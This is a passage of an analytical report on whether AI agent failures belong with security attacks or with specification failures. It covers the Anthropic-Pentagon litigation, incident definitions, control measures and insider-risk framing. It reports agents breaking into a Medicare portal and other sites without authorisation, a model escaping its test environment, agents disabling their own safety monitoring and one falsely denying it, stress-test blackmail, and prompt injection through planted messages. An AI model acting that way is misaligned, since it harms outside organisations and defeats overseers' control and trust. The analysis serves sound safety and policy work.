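The California court blocked the section 3252 designation in March, and the government appealed. During the case, government lawyers described the designation's reach more narrowly than the original orders had. They said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In its final ruling, the court held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order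 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government produced to justify its actions "slim".

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view from the start. In April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict" (MeriTalk). In September, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Henderson dissented. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

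On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

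The two rulings conflict less than it appears from the headlines, because they concern different statutes. The California judgment was based on retaliation for speech and concerned the statute that requires an "adversary". The Washington court applied the statute that uses the phrase "any person".

### Whether the law fits a supplier's own limits

Anthropic's restrictions were not an adversarial attack in the sense used here, because the company stated them openly and did nothing to make a system fail. They are also an unusual specification failure, because Claude and its contract did what Anthropic intended, but the Pentagon wanted something else. When a buyer and a supplier disagree about what a product is for, they usually renegotiate or part ways. Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

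The government's position is stronger than that makes it sound. If the depot gun relied on a model hosted by its supplier, a supplier that objected to an operation could update the model overnight so that it no longer identified targets. The soldiers at the depot would then be as exposed as if an enemy had made the change. Section 4713 covers what a person "may" do, so officials can act before any such update, and a company's refusal to give up its limits is some evidence that it would act on them. On this view, the law is about who can alter a military system, whatever their motive.

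But every supplier that updates its own hosted model has the same ability. If the ability alone were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises a similar worry in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in its refusal, and a saboteur does not announce restrictions in a contract. The specific acts in both definitions, sabotage and the malicious addition of functions, also suggest that "otherwise" was meant to cover other acts of the same kind.

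Section 3252 therefore fits Anthropic's conduct poorly, because it is hard to call a supplier with published terms an adversary. The wording of section 4713 can support the majority's reading, but only if open disagreement over use and covert interference count as one kind of risk. Merging the two affected the remedy. Whether or not the supplier was hostile, the Pentagon could have guarded against a sudden change to the model by banning unannounced updates or running a fixed copy itself, although repairs to a bad objective would have reached a fixed copy later. Neither step would have permitted the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and for those the Pentagon needed a different agreement or a different supplier.

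## Effects on threat models and incident reporting

Security teams write threat models and incident reports that normally have a space for the attacker. When the harm comes from an AI agent that nobody has tampered with, the team must either leave that space empty or fill it with something misleading.

### A threat model with no attacker

Methods differ in detail, but most threat models go through five steps. An analyst lists the asset that needs protection, the actor who might attack it, the actor's aim, the actor's capability, and the path by which the attack would reach the asset. For the server, the entries look like this:

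| Step | Planted helpdesk message | Agent that maximises raw uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The server and its data | The server and its data |
| Actor | A criminal group | Blank |
| Aim | Keep the flaw open, then steal the data | Blank |
| Capability | Can write to the helpdesk | The permissions that the company granted |
| Path | The agent reads the message and stops the updates | Blank, because no outsider enters |

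Only the asset is the same in a threat model for an adversarial attack and one for a specification failure. Both include capability, but the analyst has to estimate what a criminal group can do, whereas an agent's permissions can be looked up in a settings file.

The blanks cause trouble later, when the team decides what to work on first. Some teams rank threats by multiplying scores from 0 to 5 for intent, capability and exposure. The criminal group might get 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. The agent intends no harm, so it gets 0 × 5 × 4 = 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, although it leaves the flaw open every week that there is a patch. (The scores are invented.)

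Entering the agent as the actor, as if it were an employee who might turn against the company, only partly fixes the threat model. It works for capability, because it prompts the team to narrow the agent's permissions. It works badly for the aim, because the company itself gave the agent the aim of maximising uptime, and an analyst looking for hostility will find none. The analyst has to ask instead which actions would raise the uptime score at the company's expense, which is a question about the objective and belongs to hazard analysis.

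Some failures have a clear path but do not need an actor. Anthropic describes agents that keep notes between tasks. Such an agent may save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on, or an attacker may plant a false statement in a document so that the agent saves that. Either way, the bad note passed any checks long before the agent acts on it, and a filter on the day of the failure finds nothing. A threat model can handle this if the analyst may write "an attacker or nobody" in the actor's row. (Anthropic drew the attacks on its list from its own research, not from observed incidents.)

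### Anthropic's three cases

The three examples in the company's March 2026 filing to NIST leave different rows blank. In the email case, the user told the agent to delete last month's emails and one person's emails, meaning only those that fit both descriptions, but the agent deleted those that fit either. Suppose 1,000 emails arrived last month, 400 came from that person, and 30 fit both descriptions (these figures are also invented). The user expects to lose 30 emails but loses 1,000 + 400 − 30 = 1,370. The mailbox is plainly the asset, but the only candidates for the actor are the user who gave the order and the agent that carried it out, and the agent's reading is at least as natural as the user's.

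In the calendar case, even the asset is hard to name, because nothing of value leaks or disappears when the agent sends its message in an invitation. Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent had no email access. The agent was resourceful if the company had just never set up email, but it defeated the purpose of the restriction if the company wanted to stop it from contacting people.

Whether a threat model covers the salary case depends on how the analyst describes the asset. Suppose an agent is permitted to read a budget that gives the total pay of a two-person team as $190,000, and an offer letter that shows one of them earns $100,000. The agent can work out that the other earns $90,000 without touching "the personnel system", which is what an analyst would typically list as the asset. An analyst who had listed "what each person earns" would at least have had a reason to check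 which permitted files reveal it in combination.

### The legal definition of a security incident

The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines an incident as an actual or imminent threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", and NIST's glossary repeats this wording. Anthropic argues that its three cases fit neither the authority requirement nor the list of harms. An agent that uses the calendar access it was given arguably has lawful authority, and the harm is often an action rather than a change to data.

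The argument about authority is strong, but Anthropic does not discuss the statute's second clause. Under that clause, an occurrence also counts as an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. The clause does not require a lack of authority or a threat to the three properties.

| Case | Without lawful authority? | Threat to the three properties? | Breach of a policy? |
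|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes too many emails | Doubtful, since the user ordered a deletion | Yes, to availability | Probably not |
| Relays a message by calendar | Doubtful, since it had calendar access | Doubtful | Yes, if a rule barred it from contacting people |
| Works out salaries | Doubtful, since it could read every file | Arguably, to confidentiality | Yes, if the bar on the personnel system covered its contents |

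The gap is therefore narrower than Anthropic suggests, but it exists. The policy clause helps only where a relevant policy exists. If an agency requires patches within seven days, its uptime agent causes an incident when a patch is still not installed on the eighth. An agent that closes helpdesk tickets without solving the problems probably breaks no rule, so the agency would have no incident to report.

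NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, puts this definition into practice. By Anthropic's count, its third revision, published in April 2025, gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with "an attacker". The previous edition, from 2012, included one without an outside attacker, in which a user exposes sensitive information through a file-sharing service. Examples influence what people look for, even though they do not limit a legal definition. Anthropic adds that the guide's advice on detection concentrates on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. Checks for those signs would miss an agent that uses valid credentials to read permitted files.

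The statute binds federal agencies, and NIST's standards under it do not automatically extend to national security systems. A private company may define an incident as it likes for its own purposes, so it could add "an agent acts against its operator's intent" to the incidents covered by its response plan.

### The OECD's broader definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident by the harm that results. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

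The definition doesn't require an attacker or a decision about whether the agent had authority. The uptime agent creates a hazard when it skips the patch, and the hazard becomes an incident if an intruder gets in and does damage. The salary case might count as a violation of privacy rights. The calendar case would probably be neither a hazard nor an incident, because the definition requires harm or a plausible route to it.

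This breadth causes problems for people who respond to attacks. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a guest post on the OECD's website, points out that security incidents are only one kind of harmful event. In its example, a facial recognition camera may fail to recognise people with certain features as human, or people may alter their features so that a home security camera misses them. In the second case, responders also need to know how easy the trick is, how many attackers know it and which other products share the component. The OECD's reporting framework had no fields for this information.

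The missing fields affect what responders may publish. Security teams announce a weakness widely if attackers already know about it, and otherwise keep it quiet until there is a fix. Accidents normally call for prompt warnings to everyone at risk of the same one, but a specification failure can also require the security team's caution. A public warning that the uptime agent skips patches would help other customers, but intruders could also use it to choose which servers to attack.

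The post proposes keeping one common report and either adding fields for security incidents or flagging them for a parallel process. It also proposes a way to move cases between the two processes, since the people who first report an incident may not know whether anyone exploited a weakness. It also warns that demanding detailed attack records in a case about human rights or an injury caused by a robot can hide what matters.

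### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

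Nobody has reported that an opponent directed the agent, so on present evidence the incident was not an adversarial attack on OpenAI's system. That does not make it a specification failure. To establish that it was, an investigator would need to know what the agent's training had rewarded and how the agent understood the limits of its task. The agent may have had a bad objective, such as scoring points only for complete answers, or it may have failed in capability by mistaking a break-in for an ordinary query. The tabled documents mainly cover who told whom, and investigators cannot use them to choose between these explanations.

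In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the models had done so "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The difference matters in law because laws against hacking usually depend on authorisation, which only a website's owner can give, while direction is a matter between OpenAI and its agent.

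Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was clearly the victim, but it is less clear who the attacker was. An AI agent is not a legal person, and hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so a prosecutor would have to look at the company or its staff. The TechCrunch report linked in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) indicates that Australia began by asking whether the intrusion had broken the law.

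Existing reporting duties fit the event poorly. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds personal information to give notice when someone accesses it. That organisation was Services Australia, which did not know about the access, and OpenAI's review suggests that no personal information was involved. OpenAI relied on its own criterion instead. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI judged that the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet this criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access".

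That judgement is the clearest sign in the Australian record that a security category affects what a company discloses. If Information Age is describing the same episode, the agent had tried to get non-public data and failed. The institute lost nothing, so under a test based on access, there was no reason to tell anyone. But a failed attempt reveals as much about the agent as a successful one, which is why safety engineers in fields such as aviation collect reports of near misses. Under the OECD's definitions, the episode might have been a hazard.

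The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and the documents show how that time was spent.

| Stage, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team recorded it, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
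| Email until staff read it on 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Email until the prime minister's office and other central bodies knew | 9 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia had a report to classify. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after another incident in July. OpenAI says it then waited to tell the government because it wanted to provide a full picture. Australian officials' handling of the email can account for at most nine of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

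The category probably did some harm within those nine days. OpenAI sent a notice of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where members of the public report flaws. Services Australia's staff checked whether the flaw was real, as people do with such a tip. On 14 September the agency's chief information security officer told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", but the email had described something more serious, a model that had already read internal files and written a test file to the server. If staff had treated it as an intrusion, they would have wanted to question whoever knew most about the intruder. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny's timeline, which draws on the Guardian, puts the agency's first request for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

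However, the confusion here was between a weakness and a break-in, not between an attack and a specification failure. A notice from a human hacker might have waited just as long in the same inbox. Part of the delay also came from the once-a-day check and a weekend.

### OpenAI's other published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Smalley and Greig describe varied incidents from that summer. Agents tried unsuccessfully to breach the US Department of Education's website, and they also copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their trainers had not authorised the copying, although copying public data would not be an intrusion on most definitions.

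OpenAI considers the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the most serious case. Hugging Face made the incident public, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. A legal nonprofit has since sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, which would make the company the intruder, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The suit does not depend on showing that anyone gave the agents a bad objective, and Hugging Face's concern is that someone entered its systems without permission.

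Two later cases had no outside victim. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, so it would be premature to attribute these cases to the agents' objectives.

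The OpenAI cases are also hard to classify by authority. The agents read their instructions too broadly, so one could argue either that they acted without authority or that OpenAI had worded the authority carelessly. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, which would include these cases if acting on a misread instruction counts as uninstructed. The policy clause in the US statute is easier to apply, since an agency would surely have a rule against switching off its own monitoring. However, that statute does not govern OpenAI's internal research, and a law that protects outside victims would not have applied either. OpenAI published the cases anyway, and there is no sign that a wrong label delayed its response.

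The false denial complicates any incident report. After an ordinary intrusion, the intruder is absent and investigators work from logs. When the incident involves an uncompromised agent, they can also question the agent, which is tempting because it is quick. But an agent that denies what it did will mislead them, and if it has also weakened the monitoring, the logs may be incomplete. In its September account of the Australian breaches, OpenAI had said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, but this holds only if the agents don't tamper with the monitoring.

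### The European Commission's inquiries

Hugging Face has customers in the European Union, and the breach there became one of two subjects of a European Commission inquiry. The other was Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. As of 6 December, the Commission had taken no further action and was still assessing the replies, a spokesperson said, although formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

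The legal dispute is about where the agents were when they misbehaved, not why they did it. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to consider an agent in service because it escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

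A different theory avoids much of that argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then need to show that the developer had failed to foresee and reduce the risk, rather than that an agent was an attacker or that a company had put it into service when it escaped. This theory suits cases involving an uncompromised agent well, because the developer's duty is the same whether the failure came from a bad objective, a misunderstanding or an unidentified cause. It is uncertain whether the exemption allows this approach.

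Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Like the OECD, the Act defines an incident by its outcome, whether or not there was an attacker. The outcomes that count are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a model-hosting platform does not obviously meet any of these thresholds. If the exemption for testing applies as well, the companies may have had no duty to report. The Commission has not said publicly that either company broke this rule.

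The choice of category is unlikely to explain the timing, because the AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August, after both disclosures, and sent its requests about two months later. The category may have had more influence on the questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

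The reported topics do not include what the agents were trying to achieve. The Act's panel of independent scientists had raised that subject with Virkkunen in early October, warning that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. A question about risk assessment could cover it, and the companies may have explained it in their replies. But they could answer the security questions mainly by isolating their test environments. OpenAI has already blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and given its agents stored copies of web pages instead. This would probably have prevented the Medicare breach. If the agents' objectives were at fault, though, restricting the research environments would not change what the same agents do once a customer connects them to the live web.

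## The case for handling both together

OpenAI cut its research agents off from the live internet. The block restrains an agent with a bad objective and would also hinder one that an attacker had taken over, so OpenAI can use it without knowing which problem an agent has. Safeguards like this are a good reason to handle adversarial attack and specification failure together.

An organisation can handle adversarial attack and specification failure together in two ways. It can share controls, using the same permissions, logs and approvals against both, or it can share categories, recording both under one heading such as "AI security incident". An argument for sharing controls may not support sharing categories.

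### Controls that work whatever the cause

An organisation usually has to limit the damage before it knows what went wrong. If the same controls limit the damage from both attacks and specification failures, managers can buy them without first sorting failures by cause. If those controls also prevent most of the harm, the sorting may not be worth the effort.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, supports the first part of this argument. He describes current best practice as assuming that a model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. He applies this even where there is no attacker, because models are unpredictable. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) gave NIST similar advice for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* lists 10 factors that determine how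 risky an agent is, including most of the controls below. They expect regular human review to catch "misalignment or compromise".

| Control | Planted helpdesk message | Agent that maximises raw uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Helps: a hijacked agent can do less | Helps: the agent has fewer shortcuts |
| Isolation from sensitive systems | Helps | Helps |
| Rollback | Helps: undoes what the attacker achieved | Helps, but the agent will do the same again |
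| Human approval | Helps | Helps if the agent must act; misses a patch it leaves waiting |
| Records the agent cannot alter | Help investigators | Help investigators |
| Input filtering | Main defence | Little use: every message is genuine |
| Supply-chain checks | Main defence if the attacker tampers with a model or tool | Little use: nobody has tampered with anything |
| Fixing the agent's steps in advance | Stops a message from changing the plan | Little use: fixes the bad plan in place |
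| Review of the objective | Little use, unless the attack relies on a flaw in it | Main defence |
| Tests for specification gaming | Little use, with the same exception | Main defence |

Half of these controls help with both causes, and they include the ones that a cautious company would install first. To see how far they go, take the hosting company and the ministry again, which expected 2.06 and 0.47 failures a year. Suppose that human approval catches 80% of failures of either kind. (This figure is invented, like the earlier ones.)

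| Expected failures per year | Hosting company | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Before human approval | 2.06 | 0.47 |
| After human approval | 0.412 | 0.094 |
| Remaining specification failures | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Remaining successful attacks | 0.012 | 0.09 |

Approval is an excellent choice for both the company and the ministry, and neither had to know its own mix of causes to choose it. But the remaining problems have the same mix of causes as before, so the company still needs to fix the objective and the ministry still needs to filter messages. The 80% may not last either. Attackers can learn which requests a tired reviewer approves, and the uptime agent might too if its makers keep training it on the score.

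A shared control can also produce a misleading diagnosis. Hayum and colleagues suggest having an agent generate several possible actions and choosing the least suspicious. If every action looks suspicious, they would treat that as evidence that someone has compromised the agent. The uptime agent might produce five plans that all leave the patch waiting, because all five serve the objective it was given. The control would be right to raise an alarm, but staff who followed the advice would look for an intruder when the fault was in the objective.

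The overlap between controls for adversarial attack and specification failure is a strong argument for sharing those controls. It would be an argument for treating the two as one category only if the failures that shared controls don't prevent did not matter, or if the same repair worked for all of them. Rescorla himself covers each subject in a separate chapter.

### Models as insider risks

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies treat AI models much as they treat powerful employees. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", and he does not assume that models are malicious. Companies have spent decades learning to manage such actors by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing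 the damage they can do. Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model, where it cannot change them, and wants an authorised person to be able to stop any model in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells software for managing access and activity, so it would benefit if companies took this advice.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network apply a stronger version of the argument to government. They use an official US definition under which an insider needs only to have authorised access and to damage national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". An AI model on a classified network can meet both conditions, and they conclude that the risk from such a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. Yet most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that watch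 employees may not cover models.

The comparison rests on the claim that a capable agent, like an attacker, keeps trying until it finds a gap. Suppose there are 100 ways to delay an update, and the company's approval rule covers 99 of them. A fault that picks one at random has a 1% chance of using the uncovered way, but an agent or attacker that tries each in turn will always find it. An engineer who treated the agent as a random fault would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 100.

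*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives a further reason to reject the model of random failure. Hardware engineers can measure how long a part usually lasts, because parts wear out at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf considers hardware methods even less suitable for AI than for other software, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

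Some evidence suggests that models search for openings in this way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary of a test of 16 models from several developers. When models could reach their goals only through harmful acts, some that would normally refuse such requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic built the scenarios to put models under stress, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in such tests does not show what deployed models will do. The break-ins of summer 2026 are better evidence because they affected real organisations.

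So the claim about search holds, at least for capable agents, and defenders should plan for an agent that looks for gaps. But a programme against insiders does more than close gaps, and much of that additional work does not apply to an uncompromised agent.

Deterrence is the clearest case. Fear of dismissal or prison may restrain an employee, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. The company could subtract points whenever the agent leaves a flaw open, but this would work by correcting the agent's objective rather than by deterring it.

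Investigating motives is also of little use. Officials who vet people for access to secrets look for signs such as debts, grievances and foreign contacts. The uptime agent has none of these, and its stated objective is in a file the company wrote. Reading that file would reveal more than a background check, but it would not show an objective the agent had learned by mistake.

Finding the culprit also achieves less with an AI agent than with a human spy. Catching a spy removes the person who was passing on secrets, but if the hosting company suspends the agent on one server, the agents on its other 99 servers still have the same objective, and so will the replacement. Nadella points out that companies cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or parameter settings, which makes it even harder to establish why the model acted as it did.

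Pistillo and colleagues' recommendations reflect some of these limits. For employees, the measures they list include vetting, monitoring, and talking to those who seem to be heading toward a harmful act. For AI models, they recommend adversarial testing in realistic conditions, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold if both fail. The testing could expose a bad objective, but none of the three would correct it.

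Nadella says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment" to start with containment. That is a reasonable order of work, but some of his measures do little about a bad specification. Stopping the uptime agent mid-task would leave the server unpatched, which is the failure the company wants to avoid, so the emergency brake needs an administrator standing by to install the update. He also recommends that no model check its own work, but even a reviewing model from another developer would help little if the company gave it the same objective.

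The insider comparison also tends to blur the distinction between attack and specification failure. Nadella names two causes, mistakes and compromise, and then advises companies to "assume a model is compromised". Constantin (2026) reports both causes in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, but the headline mentions only compromise. An agent that faithfully pursues a badly written objective is not compromised, and it has not exactly made a mistake either.

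Other researchers have used the insider comparison without an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat" that arises from a wrong goal learned in training. Its threat model lists the attacker's position as "None" and the attacker's knowledge as "N/A", which is more honest than inventing an attacker to fill those fields. The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect this threat, because by definition the agent behaves well until then. That may be true of an agent that hides its goals or meets conditions nobody tested. But the uptime agent would fail any test that included a patch with a restart, and a team that accepted the survey's claim might not run one.

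The guidance on human insiders can still be useful as a checklist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared British guidance on insiders with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Both treated sabotage as a central risk. But the safety case did not cover the possibility that an AI might help another hostile party gain access, or that a person and an AI might together cause harm that neither fully intended.

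The insider argument gives defenders good reason to use the same access and activity controls for both attack and specification failure, and to stop treating an agent's failures as random. It doesn't show that the two problems belong in one category, because much of what makes insider programmes work depends on people having motives of their own.

### Failures that fall between two teams

Some failures require both an attacker and a badly written objective. For example, an attacker might slow down an update so that an agent skips it, because the agent's penalty for skipping updates is too small. In a large company, the network team might see some junk traffic but no break-in, while the AI team sees an agent that followed its objective when an update took unusually long. Each team could reasonably close its own case. A joint team would be more likely to notice that the two events happened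 on the same night.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* makes the general case for such cooperation. Its proposal is to bring both perspectives into risk management while keeping the definitions apart, and part of the reason is mathematical. In the notation used earlier for attacks on image classifiers, the two aims are

safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x, y)

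security: choose θ to minimise the average of the highest L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Training a model for the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues did, can make it less accurate on typical pictures, so the aims sometimes conflict.

Suppose model A labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 10% of altered ones, while model B labels 85% and 45% correctly. A buyer who averages these into one "robustness" score gets 52.5 for A and 65 for B, and chooses B. That is the right choice for a border checkpoint, but A would be better for a museum that wants to sort its photographs and doesn't expect anyone to tamper with them. To manage the trade-off, somebody has to be responsible for both numbers and keep them separate. The army faced the same problem with the depot guns, which each passed one acceptance test and failed the other.

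The 2024 paper also warns that when people conflate the two subjects, they tend to neglect one of them. In one developer's report on a language model, the word "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never referring to the security of AI. A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security". The history of medical devices is more persuasive, because a general duty to manage risk was not enough there. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a law followed in 2022.

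In a joint framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, specification failure is the neglected problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines safety and security separately, then says it will use the terms interchangeably because either kind of failure can harm users. Its list of risks includes a clear specification failure, in which an agent asked to "plan my day efficiently" cancels a doctor's appointment to make the day more productive. But when the framework was tested on a research assistant, all 22 scenarios involved either an attack or a request for something the assistant should not provide, such as information on making methamphetamine. This was only one case study, and a research assistant has no calendar to clear, but it could have favoured long reports over accurate ones, and none of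 the 2,310 tests checked for that kind of problem.

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory took the opposite approach, using a single monitor for all kinds of failure and labelling the causes separately. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises earlier lists for putting prompt injection, which is a source of risk, next to unauthorised access, which is something the agent does. It labels each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

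The monitor's results suggest that detecting a failure and explaining it are quite different tasks. In 500 simulated runs, half of them unsafe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly judged 90% as safe or unsafe, but it named the right source, out of eight, for only 41.6% of the unsafe runs. Small models the laboratory trained for the purpose reached 92.8% and 82.0% on the same two measures. Newer general models may do better than GPT-5.2, and the laboratory generated its training and test runs by the same method, which probably helped its own models.

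This is encouraging for sharing controls, because a monitor can halt an unsafe run without identifying the cause. It also shows that detecting a failure well doesn't provide the diagnosis needed to repair it. The labels are uneven: six of the eight sources involve malicious or manipulated material, while a single one, "inherent" failures, covers hallucination, faulty reasoning and misalignment. A developer who received that label would still not know whether to rewrite the objective. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the same three dimensions and adds finer labels for new settings, so this could improve.

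Teams can also share their analysis. STPA, the hazard analysis that the Five Eyes agencies recommend, began as a safety method, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) credits Young and Leveson with the argument for extending it to security. The paper also describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a NIST guide to risk assessment to find conflicting safety and security constraints. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to identify what an agent might do wrong and then, to prevent those errors, applies a security technique that restricts where data may flow. Most earlier research on using that technique for agents focused on prompt injection.

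A joint analysis still needs separate entries for causes such as "penalty too small" and "attacker slows the download", because labelling both "AI failure" would make it useless. None of these works compares organisations with joint teams to those with separate ones, so the idea that separate teams miss more remains a plausible guess.

### Proposals for separate regulatory categories

Some writers want the law to keep the two subjects apart. *For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, complains that regulators often group safety and security together, and may then treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter when its purpose is to protect people. The post classes the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14) as safety obligations, and describes Article 15 as the core of the Act's security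 obligations.

That division is too neat. Article 15 also requires accuracy and resilience to ordinary errors, which don't involve attackers, and the post first lists the article as relevant to safety. The post also classifies preventing agents from copying themselves as protection from "malicious human actors", although an agent might copy itself without any such person involved. If a careful advocate of separate categories can misclassify a case, busy regulators will too.

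Lin and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. Safety regulation would emphasise testing before deployment, and security regulation would require cybersecurity standards and incident response. But the uptime agent needs incident response as much as a hijacked agent does, and developers should also test for planted messages before deployment. If lawmakers divided the tools as well as the causes, they would create new gaps. Lin and colleagues also call for an integrated approach throughout a system's life, which fits better with separate definitions than with separate sets of tools.

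The lawyer anticipates several objections, including that engineers often work on both problems at once and that rigid categories could isolate teams from each other. These are good objections to separate departments, but weaker ones to separate entries in a risk assessment, since one engineer can fill in both. However, dealing with two regulators and two sets of forms could take up time that a small company's only engineer needs for fixing the agent.

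Khlaaf's account of risk assessment offers a way to limit that drawback. Khlaaf treats a threat as one type of hazard, so an assessor can do threat modelling within a wider safety assessment. The reverse works badly because threat modelling is poorly suited to harm that the system itself causes. So if one subject has to contain the other, safety should contain security, but the cybersecurity agencies have mostly done the opposite.

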